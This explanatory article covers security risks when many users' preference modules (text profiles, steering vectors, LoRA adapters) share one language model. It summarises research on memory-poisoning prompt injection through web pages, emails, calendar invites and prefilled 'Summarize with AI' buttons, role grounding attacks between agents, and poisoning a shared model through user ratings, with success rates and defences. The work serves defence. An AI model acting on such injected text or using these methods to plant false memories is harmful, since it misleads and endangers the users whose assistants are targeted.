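# Security risks when many users' preference modules share one language model

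## What is a preference module, and what do its users share?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train such a model once, at great expense, and offer it to everyone, but people want different things from it. One user likes short answers, another wants every step of a derivation, and a third needs recipes that avoid an allergen. A separate model for each person would mean storing and running billions of numbers per user. Providers can instead keep a single *base model*, whose weights all users share, and attach a small *preference module* for each user. The module may consist of text, a list of numbers or extra weights.

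Sharing one language model among many users' preference modules raises several security problems. Outsiders can plant false preferences in a user's module. A server that handles many users can leak data from one to another or mix up their modules. An adapter (a module made of extra weights) from an untrusted source can carry hidden behaviour, and any module can reveal private facts about the person it describes. Which of these can happen, and to whom, depends on the form of the module and on which parts of the server users share.

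### Profiles and steering vectors

The simplest module is a *profile*, which is text about the user that the server puts in the prompt with the user's question. The model's weights do not change. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2025) describes two main ways of producing this text. A summariser can condense the user's history into a short description, which saves space but loses detail. A retriever can search the history for records related to the question, which keeps the detail but sometimes brings in irrelevant material.

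ChatGPT's memory is a familiar example. According to OpenAI, the older "saved memories" were created only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a process called dreaming, which reviews past chats in the background to curate memories. Users can switch the two kinds of memory on or off separately, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* The difference matters for security because a background process can add an entry to a user's profile without the user asking for it.

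A *steering vector* leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the model's internal state. As the model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, the activation. Adding a fixed list to it shifts the style or content of the text that follows. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, derive such a list from the user's own complaints. A user reads a first answer, then asks for a shorter one or for the missing derivation. The method records the activation for the answer before the feedback, h₀, and for the answer after it, h₁. The average of the differences over the user's S past sessions is the vector:

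v = (1/S) Σ (h₁ − h₀)

For a new question, the server adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength c, to the activation at one chosen layer. Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, each played by a language model with a hidden biography, and had another model judge which answers each user would prefer. With the open model Qwen3-8B, the best setting raised the Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise comparisons, from 1364 to 1605. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes little space to store, about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

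### LoRA

An *adapter* adds weights of its own. Its commonest kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that turn a list of inputs x into a list of outputs h. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, alters every entry of a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

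h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands these to d numbers. The constant α scales the adapter's effect. B is zero when training starts, so a new adapter initially doesn't change the model's output.

Suppose a base model has 32 layers, and a provider attaches rank-8 adapters to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each layer. Each A and each B holds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, so the adapter adds 65,536 parameters per adapted matrix. Across all 64 matrices, that makes about 4.2 million parameters, which take up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. A base model of 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at the same precision, roughly 1,700 times as much. Hu and colleagues made a similar calculation for the much larger GPT-3 and found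 that a hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes if they share the base, and 35 terabytes if each is a full copy.

Published adapters tend to be bigger than the one in this example. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven base models and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of them adapt all seven large matrices in each layer. The median file for a base model of 8 billion parameters is 160 mebibytes, partly because people usually store adapters at four bytes per number. Private adapters trained on a single user's history may look different.

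### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained a LoRA adapter on each user's own history. They called the method One PEFT Per User (PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA). They first trained the base model, Llama-2-7B, on the tasks with other people's data, then froze it and trained the personal adapters, testing on the 100 users with the longest histories. When asked to tag films as a given user would, the model chose the right tag 47.8% of the time without any information about the user. One retrieved item from the user's history raised this to 58.7%, and the adapter alone raised it to 60.0%. The adapter, a written profile and a retrieved item together raised it to 64.8%.

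A user may have several kinds of module at once, and each needs its own protection. Tan and colleagues recommend the adapter alone, without a profile or retrieval, for users who put privacy first, because their history then doesn't have to enter a central model's prompt. This benefit depends on where the adapter is trained, since a provider that trains it on its own machines has to see the history anyway.

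The method's weakness is the storage and training time it needs for each user. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports 17 megabytes and about 20 minutes of training per user on one graphics processor, for the task of predicting product ratings. The 4.2 million parameters of the worked example would also take about 17 megabytes at four bytes each. For a million users, the training alone would take about 38 years of processor time, and it may have to be repeated as people's preferences change.

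Their alternative, Per-Pcs, assembles a new user's adapter from parts of other people's. It begins with a limited number of users, 50 by default, who agree to share. The system trains an adapter for each of them and cuts it into pieces, a piece being the A and B for one matrix. Each piece also receives a gate, a short list of numbers that indicates the kind of input it suits. When a new user arrives, the system runs that user's history through the model, compares the activations in each layer with the gates, and picks the pieces that match best. The new user's update for that layer is a weighted sum:

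ΔW = Σ wₛBₛAₛ

where s runs over the chosen sharers. Nobody has to train anything for the new user, and the server stores only the numbers of the pieces and their weights. Tan and colleagues report 38 times less storage than with One PEFT Per User and 7 times less computing time, at 99.28% of its performance on classification tasks. The price is that weights trained on one person's history now act on another person's answers, a path between users that separate adapters do not open.

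*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid per-user training. Its system, Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. The base model first summarises the user's history, and a retriever adds the records that best fit the current question. An embedding model turns this text into a list of numbers. P2P adds a marker to the list to identify a layer and a matrix within it, and the hypernetwork outputs A and B for that matrix. It produces the complete rank-8 adapter in a single pass.

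At deployment, P2P was 33 times faster than One PEFT Per User. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, P2P averaged 58.0% accuracy on classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for individually trained adapters, although the trained adapters were clearly better at sorting news articles and predicting ratings. All P2P users depend on the same hypernetwork, which learned from many people's histories, and the text of a user's profile determines the weights it generates.

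Users share even more in one family of designs that Liu and colleagues describe. These designs train a single adapter on everybody's data and distinguish people only by a user identifier or a small user vector.

### Many adapters in one batch

A server can use an adapter in two ways. It can merge the adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. The merged model runs at full speed, but those 14 gigabytes then serve only one user. Or the server can leave W unchanged and compute the adapter's term separately. In the worked example, this adds 65,536 multiplications per adapted matrix and token, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million needed for W itself.

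The unmerged form works better wherever many users share a machine, because it allows *batching*, in which the server computes the next token for a whole group of requests together. A graphics processor (GPU) serving a single user is largely idle while it generates an answer. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that going from one request to 32 lengthened each step, which produces one token per request, from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts and from 17 to 34 for longer ones.

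For row i of the batch, which belongs to user u(i), the computation reads:

hᵢ = Wxᵢ + (α/r)B₍ᵤ₍ᵢ₎₎A₍ᵤ₍ᵢ₎₎xᵢ

The first term uses the same W in every row, so one large multiplication handles the whole batch. For the second term, the GPU must gather a different A and B for each user. If Ana's requests fill rows 1 and 2 and Ben's fills row 3, the GPU applies W to all three rows, Ana's matrices to the first two, and Ben's to the third. These multiplications don't mix data between Ana's rows and Ben's. This separation depends on the index u(i), and a wrong index would give Ben an answer shaped by Ana's preferences.

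Two systems from late 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, made it practical to serve many adapters from one base model. Punica keeps a single copy of the base model on each GPU and groups the rows of a batch by adapter. The Punica paper reports 12 times the throughput of existing systems. S-LoRA stores all adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs, so one GPU can serve thousands of adapters. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives personalised assistants as a possible use.

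Kliukovkin counted at least 62 systems by November 2026, half of them dated that year. The ideas that have reached production are mostly from the first generation. The widely used serving program vLLM credits its adapter routines to Punica. Its competitor SGLang combines techniques from Punica and S-LoRA to run different adapters within one batch, according to SGLang's *LoRA Serving*. llama.cpp instead keeps requests with different adapters in separate batches.

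It is much less clear how many providers run a separate adapter for each user. The median system in Kliukovkin's survey used 20 adapters in its main experiment, and only ten systems reported any run with a thousand or more. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that shows which adapter each request used. One of the surveyed papers describes a service with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the top five received over 70% of requests. That looks more like a few popular adapters and many rarely used ones than one adapter per user.

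### The path of one request

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. During *prefill*, it reads the whole prompt and computes a key and a value for every token at every layer, which it uses when processing later tokens. During *decode*, it writes the answer token by token, and each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server saves these in the *KV cache* so it doesn't have to recompute them. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced vLLM, divided this cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens that can be stored anywhere in memory, much as an operating system handles pages.

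The server can also keep blocks after the request that produced them has finished. If two prompts begin with the same tokens and the same weights process them, the keys and values for those tokens match, and a *prefix cache* lets the second request reuse them. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server identifies matching blocks by a cache key, a fingerprint computed from the tokens in the block, the cache key of the preceding block, and extra values such as the adapter's identifier. Because each cache key depends on the one before it, a match on the third block implies a match on the first two. Only full blocks can be reused, so with blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse eight. An operator can also add a *cache salt*, a value that limits reuse to requests with the same salt.

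Now suppose Ana has both a short profile and an adapter, and asks her assistant for a dinner recipe.

1. The server identifies her. A front end checks her account and finds the modules that belong to it. In Punica a request then consists of an adapter's identifier and a prompt; vLLM accepts the adapter's name in the field that otherwise names the model. *Shared: the front end and the records that link accounts to modules.*

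2. It fetches her modules. The profile goes into the prompt as text. The adapter moves from main memory to the GPU, unless it is there already, which took about 2 milliseconds in Punica. *Shared: the profile database, the adapter store and the GPU's memory.*

3. It consults the prefix cache. Ana's prompt opens with the assistant's standard instructions, as everybody's does, but her adapter changes the keys and values, so she can reuse only blocks computed under that adapter. A user with nothing but a text profile could reuse the standard instructions from anyone, up to the first block in which the two prompts differ. *Shared: the prefix cache, within the limits that the cache key and any salt impose.* A match makes the answer start sooner, and another user may be able to notice that.

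4. Her request joins a batch. Punica sends it to the busiest GPU that still has room, with at most 32 requests on each. *Shared: the GPU, the base weights and the batch.*

5. The model processes the rest of the prompt. W acts on all rows and Ana's A and B on hers. The server stores the new keys and values in a common pool of memory. In S-LoRA that pool also holds the adapters, so one user's cached text may lie next to another user's weights. *Shared: the memory pool.*

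6. The model writes the answer. Every step yields one token for each request in the batch, and the front end sends Ana's tokens back to her. Once she has her recipe the server releases her blocks, but vLLM leaves their contents in the prefix cache until it needs the space. *Shared: processing time, and the cache that remains.*

If the assistant has automatic memory, a background process may also go through the conversation and add points from it to Ana's profile, including points that came from a web page or document the assistant read for her.

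### Four attackers

The provider and anyone who takes over its servers can reach everything along this path. Four other attackers have less access, and each starts from a different point.

An attacker who writes a web page, an email or a document needs no account, because the assistant adds the text to the prompt when it reads it. Another user of the server has an ordinary account and sends ordinary requests, which pass through the same batches and caches as Ana's. The publisher of an adapter supplies numbers that are used in the model's computation. Some servers make this easier by loading new adapters while they run, a feature that the vLLM project calls risky in production because users may help manage the adapters. The fourth attacker has a copy of the module, or sees the answers it shapes, and wants to learn about its owner.

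Research on serving has paid little attention to any of them. Kliukovkin found that one of the 62 systems has trust as a design goal and that none deals with admitting untrusted adapters or keeping one tenant (a customer or user) from slowing down another. Judging by their abstracts, three other papers appear to address fairness, isolation or trusted execution.

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | What stays out of direct reach |
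|---|---|---|
| Someone whose content the assistant reads | The prompt, for as long as the content is in it; through the prompt, any memory that the assistant writes to the user's profile | The weights, the server and other users' requests |
| Another user of the same server | Their own answers and response times; indirectly, the shared batch, memory pool and prefix cache | Other users' prompts, modules and answers |
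| The publisher of an adapter | The A and B matrices in every request that uses the adapter | The base weights, and requests that use other adapters |
| Someone who holds a copy of a module or sees its outputs | The text of a profile, or the numbers in a vector or adapter; with outputs alone, only the personalised answers | The history from which the module was made |

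## Can an outsider change what an assistant believes its user prefers?

An outsider can change what an assistant believes its user prefers if the assistant reads something the outsider wrote, such as a web page or an email, and saves part of it to the user's profile. Researchers have done this to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi. How often it works depends heavily on how the assistant's memory is built, especially on what the assistant saves without being asked.

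### How text enters a profile

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort the ways into memory by what sets off a write and what determines its content. In a direct write, an instruction does both. If Ana tells her assistant to remember that she is allergic to nuts, it stores that statement. In an inferred write, the model judges what is worth keeping. Dash and colleagues describe one direct and three inferred channels:

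- *Explicit instruction.* The assistant finds a request to remember something and carries it out.
- *Standing policy.* The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions for every conversation, tells the model to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any incoming text can then set off a write.
- *Compaction.* When a session ends or grows too long, the system condenses it into a summary and saves that.
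- *Experience.* After finishing a task, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

Saved procedures are working instructions that contain little information about the user, but all the other channels can produce false preferences. Most of ChatGPT's older saved memories were direct writes, while the background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" makes inferred ones.

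Each channel can record a stranger's text as the user's wishes. A language model receives the user's messages, web pages and emails as a single sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell who wrote which part. A sentence on a web page worded as a request to remember something may trigger a direct write. Inferred writes don't need a request, because a summariser that treats the whole conversation alike will condense Ana's words and those of a web page into the same few lines. The resulting entry, "the user prefers X", doesn't show that a stranger supplied it, and according to Dash and colleagues, agents typically store such entries without further checks.

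The effect then outlasts the conversation. Ordinary *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in content that a model reads, works only while that content is in the prompt. But after one successful write to memory, the assistant itself adds the poisoned entry to later prompts as trusted background, perhaps weeks after Ana closed the page.

Dash and colleagues measured how much the design of the memory matters using MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which hostile content reaches an agent through a file, an email or another outside source. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. On average across attack types, the hostile content entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. When it did, it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type gives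 overall success rates of 0.5% to 9% on OpenClaw and 26% to 70% on Hermes.

Hermes saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Free saving and automatic recall help an agent with long tasks, so the safer design is less useful for them. The rates are rough guides, because the benchmark supplied emails, Slack messages and web pages as labelled blocks of text instead of letting the agent fetch them as it would in real use.

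### Attacks on products

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions for Google's Gemini in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and followed the instructions. With this and similar methods, they demonstrated attacks that deleted appointments and, in one case, opened the windows of a flat. They listed poisoning of Gemini's long-term memory, called Saved Info, among their five classes of threat, but did not repeat an earlier demonstration of it from a blog post. They rated the harm from disinformation planted this way as minor. They informed Google in February 2025, and it added confirmations for sensitive actions and improved its detection of injected instructions before the findings became public.

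By early 2026, companies were trying the same thing for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, some in health and finance.

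Microsoft counted attempts but did not give a success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. But the button puts the text in the user's own input field, so a check based only on the input channel would not detect the attack.

### How often a false memory takes hold

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages of an attack separately. The attacker controls one document that the user gives the assistant, but can't see the model's weights, its system prompt or the user's memories. To succeed, the attacker needs the system to store a false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it.

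The researchers built 700 test cases from real kinds of document, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personality. In the other 200, it was about actions, such as how the assistant should use its tools. An automated search produced one reusable attack text that works with many documents and false memories. The researchers tested it on six models current in the spring of 2026, with two kinds of memory. In the first, the model saves memories by calling a tool, as in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the second, a separate program such as Mem0 monitors the conversation and selects what to keep.

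| Model | False preference stored, model's own tool | False preference stored, separate program | False preference used once retrieved | False instruction for action stored, model's own tool | False instruction used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
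| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

The rates of use in the table are for later conversations on a related topic. The system retrieved a false preference in 90% to 95% of related conversations but in only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. A false belief that Ana likes a certain brand of pasta may shape her next recipe but will rarely affect answers to her tax questions. Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated how often the whole attack succeeds, from document to changed behaviour. For related topics, the success rate ranged from 41% to 74% for preferences and from 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. For unrelated topics, it never exceeded 5%.

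Claude Sonnet 4.6 best resisted storing false memories, often by refusing openly. But once a false instruction was in its context as an apparently saved memory, the model followed it in 60% of cases. The surrounding software also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some of the attacks on the public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This shows that the attack works on products, but the rates can't be used to estimate how often it works, because the researchers chose only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

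Most of the defences they tested are extra instructions to the model. A plain warning not to save memories on behalf of outside content protected Gemini completely, but GPT-5.4 still stored 97% of the false preferences. An automatically optimised warning brought every model to 6% or less. When the researchers let the attacker adapt to that warning, storage of false preferences rose to 65% on Kimi and 15% on GPT-5.5. For DeepSeek, the paper gives 22% in the text and 25% in a table. Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.

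Another method, *spotlighting*, wraps outside content in markers and reminds the model not to form memories from it. No instruction protected all six models. Spotlighting combined with the plain warning held the adaptive attack to 3% or less on four of them, but GPT-5.4 still stored 26% and DeepSeek 56%.

Software that inspects the documents themselves looks more promising. The best scanner located the hostile passage with a score above 0.96, and classifiers that read the model's internal activations also separated poisoned from harmless documents well. But both have to recognise something unusual about the text. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on their own attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or similar patterns, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting it to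 memory poisoning did not help.

### A true statement about the wrong person

An attacker may be able to change what an assistant believes its user prefers without making a false statement. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, studied agents that read one another's posts on a social platform to learn from each other's experience. Suppose Carl's agent publishes a conversation in which Carl, labelled "user", says that he prefers a certain weather service. Ana's agent reads the post and saves the note "the user prefers this weather service" in Ana's profile, where "the user" means Ana, so Carl's preference is now recorded as hers.

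Bu and colleagues call this a *role grounding attack*, because the memory system has to work out which person the role "user" stands for. They tested it on a simulated platform with five memory systems, six models and 500 later requests that required the agent to choose a tool. The victim's agent chose the attacker's tool 92% of the time on average. Another version added a preference about how to do the task, meant to make the agent give the tool private data. It succeeded 70% of the time on average, with rates of 18% to 66% for the two GPT-5.6 models and 68% to 97% for the others.

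The mistake arises when the system writes the memory. In the three memory systems that Bu and colleagues examined, between 76% and 99% of the stored entries attributed the preference to the victim's user and omitted the attacker. When asked to label each entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other", Mem0 chose "my owner" for 92% of the entries, and A-MEM and Hindsight did so for all of them. The error was therefore in how the systems interpreted the post, not just in how they worded the entries. When an entry did keep the right owner, the attack succeeded only about 9% of the time.

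Checking for false content does not catch this attack, because Carl really does prefer the service. Bu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna review posts in five categories. It flagged the *Hidden in Memory* attack in every category and passed the role grounding attack in every category, with at least 98% confidence. Checking for unknown or disguised authors also fails. The platform labelled each post with the agent that published it, and the label stayed attached while the memory system processed the text, but the label does not show whom a word inside the post refers to. Bu and colleagues conclude that memory systems must keep each preference tied to the person who holds it, but they did not test a defence that does so.

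### When the user really has changed

A blunter rule would accept preferences only from the user's own messages. This would probably keep Carl's taste in weather services out of Ana's profile. But it would also discard genuine information from other sources, and it would still let in hostile text that Ana pastes into the chat herself.

People do change their minds, which makes an outsider's influence harder to detect. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations and, weeks later, receives a request for short summaries without code. The user may have taken a management job, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking after a long answer. The request may also come from an attacker's document.

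They prove a limit on simple rules. Take any rule that uses only two facts: the channel through which a new claim arrived, and the time since something last confirmed the belief that it contradicts. Against the worst attacker that their assumptions allow,

share of injected claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well those two facts distinguish attacks from genuine changes when the attacker imitates a genuine change as closely as possible. If δ were 0.3, a rule that accepted 20% of the injected claims would have to reject at least half of the genuine changes. To do better, a system needs more information, from the rest of the user's history or from the user.

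Their system, CAPTURE, uses both. It handles a new message or document as follows:

1. A small language model extracts any preference and records its source, whether it applies everywhere or only in one area, and whether it sounds permanent or temporary. About seven in ten events contain no preference, and for these the model should return nothing.

2. A second component, the gate, compares the claim with a running estimate of what the user wants. The estimate also changes with elapsed time, so a contradiction after nine days of silence counts differently from one in the middle of a busy afternoon.

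3. The gate assigns probabilities to six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user. It asks when the probabilities are spread too evenly to justify a choice. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions.

4. The system files an accepted belief as stable, contextual or transient, and the three fade at different speeds. With the published rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per day, nine days without confirmation leave a stable belief with 91% of its weight, a contextual one with 41% and a transient one with 1%, before a learned adjustment. Replacing a stable belief takes repeated evidence, so one sentence can't redefine the user.

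5. A quarantined claim can't influence any answer. If further evidence supports it, the system releases it. Otherwise it deletes the claim after about 14 days.

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated episodes from 96 users and compared it with four baselines. The first always favours recent information. The second, StateMem, replaces an old belief whenever a new claim contradicts it. The third, a provenance filter, accepts only updates from the user's channel. The fourth is a more conventional neural network trained on the same labels as CAPTURE. In the table, the adaptive attacker knows CAPTURE's released weights, and the outside testers are twelve people who wrote their attacks without seeing the researchers' own.

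| Method | Genuine changes followed | Attacks that succeed | With an adaptive attacker | With outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent information | 85.7% | 51.6% | not tested | 50.4% |
| StateMem | 81.5% | 34.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| Provenance filter | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| Conventional network, same labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% | 18.3% |

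The provenance filter does better than CAPTURE when the source alone is enough to identify the attack. Against instructions in outside documents, it let 4.8% of attacks succeed, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. It also does slightly better against the adaptive attacker, though the difference is within the margin of error. But when the user pastes in a passage that an attacker wrote, 43.6% of attacks got past the filter, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. The prefilled prompts that Microsoft found would pose a similar difficulty, since they too arrive as the user's own text. The filter also follows fewer genuine changes in preference, because some reach the assistant indirectly, for example in a summarised document.

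Most of CAPTURE's advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples of genuine and false changes. The conventional network, which had the same training, comes close on every measure except those involving attacks. The episodes are also synthetic, and a system can learn patterns peculiar to the program that generated its data. To check this, Hossain and colleagues replayed the histories of 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE's lead over StateMem in answer quality shrank only from 5.4 to 4.5 percentage points, but the researchers had written the attacks in this test themselves. CAPTURE adds about 0.6 seconds of processing per turn.

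### An office assistant that saves every email

Many assistants have no filter. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) adapted five published memory designs to an assistant that handles email and calendars, and ran each with four models. Their attack, GhostWriter, is a single message sent to the user's inbox or calendar. In one of the 16 scenarios, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address and later sends the attacker a message the user meant for the colleague.

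The attack text entered memory in about 98% of trials, because these designs store nearly everything they receive. It then changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60%. The lowest rate, 28%, came from ExpeL, which stores past attempts at a task as examples to learn from rather than as facts. Prompt injection detectors gave little protection. One missed every attack. Another, based on a GPT model, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

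Torres and colleagues propose a defence, AM-Sentry, that screens memories twice. Before the assistant saves an item, a language model scores it, and fixed formulas turn the scores into a decision. The middle of its three levels of strictness uses four scores between 0 and 1: future usefulness u, reliability r, type t (1 for an instruction, 0 for a plain fact) and origin o (1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email). It saves the item only if

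0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

An instruction from an untrusted email scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 on the second test and fails, while the same instruction from the user scores 0 and passes. The strictest level replaces the four scores with a seven-point checklist and adds a second model, which checks for signs that an attack has misled the first. When the assistant later retrieves memories, another screen removes any that are irrelevant to the question, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from an untrusted source.

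The middle level still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level admitted an average of 15% with the three larger models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which could not apply the checklist properly. Adding the screen at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that changed behaviour to below 12% on average, and to 20% with Llama.

The loss of usefulness was small. Torres and colleagues had the assistants work through a simulated week of emails and meetings, including changed deadlines, and then tested their recall and use of tools. For A-Mem, the design they report in most detail, the stricter settings reduced the similarity between the assistant's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Usefulness fell more with Llama, because it also blocked legitimate memories.

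These results are probably too favourable to the defence. The attacker didn't know about AM-Sentry, so didn't try to evade it, whereas adaptation roughly doubled the success of attacks on CAPTURE and defeated several of the warnings in *Hidden in Memory*. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. Finally, a made-up working week may not include the messages that such a filter wrongly rejects.

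Commercial products have begun to use checks of this kind. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot strips suspected injections from content before saving a memory, and checks explicit requests to save against what the user asked for. It also logs each change to memory, and an organisation's security staff can search the log. Microsoft recommends recording where every memory came from, keeping users separate with ordinary software instead of instructions to the model, and checking memories again on retrieval. The document gives no figures on how many attacks get through. For a user with a text profile, the simplest remedy is still to open the list of saved memories and delete anything unfamiliar.

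### Profiles turned into weights

Dash, Pulipaka, Bu, Hossain, Torres and their colleagues all ran their poisoning experiments on memories stored as text. Some personalised systems, such as Tan and colleagues' Profile-to-PEFT, turn such text into an adapter. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a version for phones that generates a LoRA adapter from information about the user and attaches it to the base model for every later query.

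No published experiment appears to have tested whether a false entry in the source text survives this conversion and changes the assistant's answers. Hossain and colleagues state that CAPTURE does not cover weight poisoning. Studies of other routes to the weights, such as backdoored adapters or false feedback that alters the shared model, do not answer the question because the attacker supplies the weights or training data directly.

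The results for text may not carry over to adapters, where the risk could be smaller or larger. A false entry might have little effect among the many others that shape the adapter. If it did have an effect, that effect might be wider than a text memory's, because the adapter acts on every answer, while a text memory mostly matters when the system retrieves it for a related question. It would also be harder to remove. Ana can read a false sentence in her profile and delete it, but she can't find its effect among the adapter's several million numbers. Correcting the text wouldn't help until the system generated a new adapter, which the phone system is meant to do only once, or infrequently.

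## What passes between users when their modules are trained together?

If a provider trains each user's module only on that user's data, the training passes nothing from one user to another. Many personalised systems instead learn from many users at once, because this saves money and helps users with little history. One user's data can then change another user's answers, and the shared part of the system can reveal whose data was used to train it. Researchers have demonstrated both effects, though not on a large language model with a separate module for each user.

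| Design | What users share | What one user's data can influence |
|---|---|---|
| A module trained alone, as in One PEFT Per User | A frozen base model | That user's answers only |
| Ratings that update the base model | The updated weights | Everyone's answers |
| A shared representation with a small part for each user | The network that turns each input into a list of numbers | The shared network, and through it every user's results |
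| A pool of adapter pieces, as in Per-Pcs | The pieces that some users agree to share | If the user is a sharer, the answers of everyone whose adapter contains the sharer's pieces |
| A common basis for compressing adapters | A set of directions fitted to many adapters | Every adapter that the system rebuilds from the basis |

### Ratings that retrain the base model

Many chat services let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The provider can periodically train the base model on these ratings, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers people liked. Since everyone uses the same weights, a rating Ana gives in one conversation can affect the answer Ben gets to a different question.

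Training a shared model on users' ratings seemed safe because honest users far outnumber malicious ones, and users can't write the answers they rate. Earlier research also suggested that preference training changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can only send prompts and rate the answers. But the attacker can use a prompt to get a false statement from the model, then rate it highly. After training, the model may repeat the statement to people whose prompts contain nothing from the attacker.

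The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used a public dataset of ratings to stand in for honest users. Their main training method was KTO, which learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In most tests the retrained model chose between a true and a false statement, and in others it answered freely.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's ratings | Honest ratings | Test | Result after training |
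|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 200 | 1,800 | Choice of two | 51% or 65% false, depending on the variant (5% before) |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | Choice of two | 85% false (27% without the attack) |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | Choice of two | 73% false (32% without the attack) |
| Code that skips a security check | 200 | 1,800 | Writing code | 60% insecure |
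| False facts | 5,000 | 5,000 | Free answers | 16% false |

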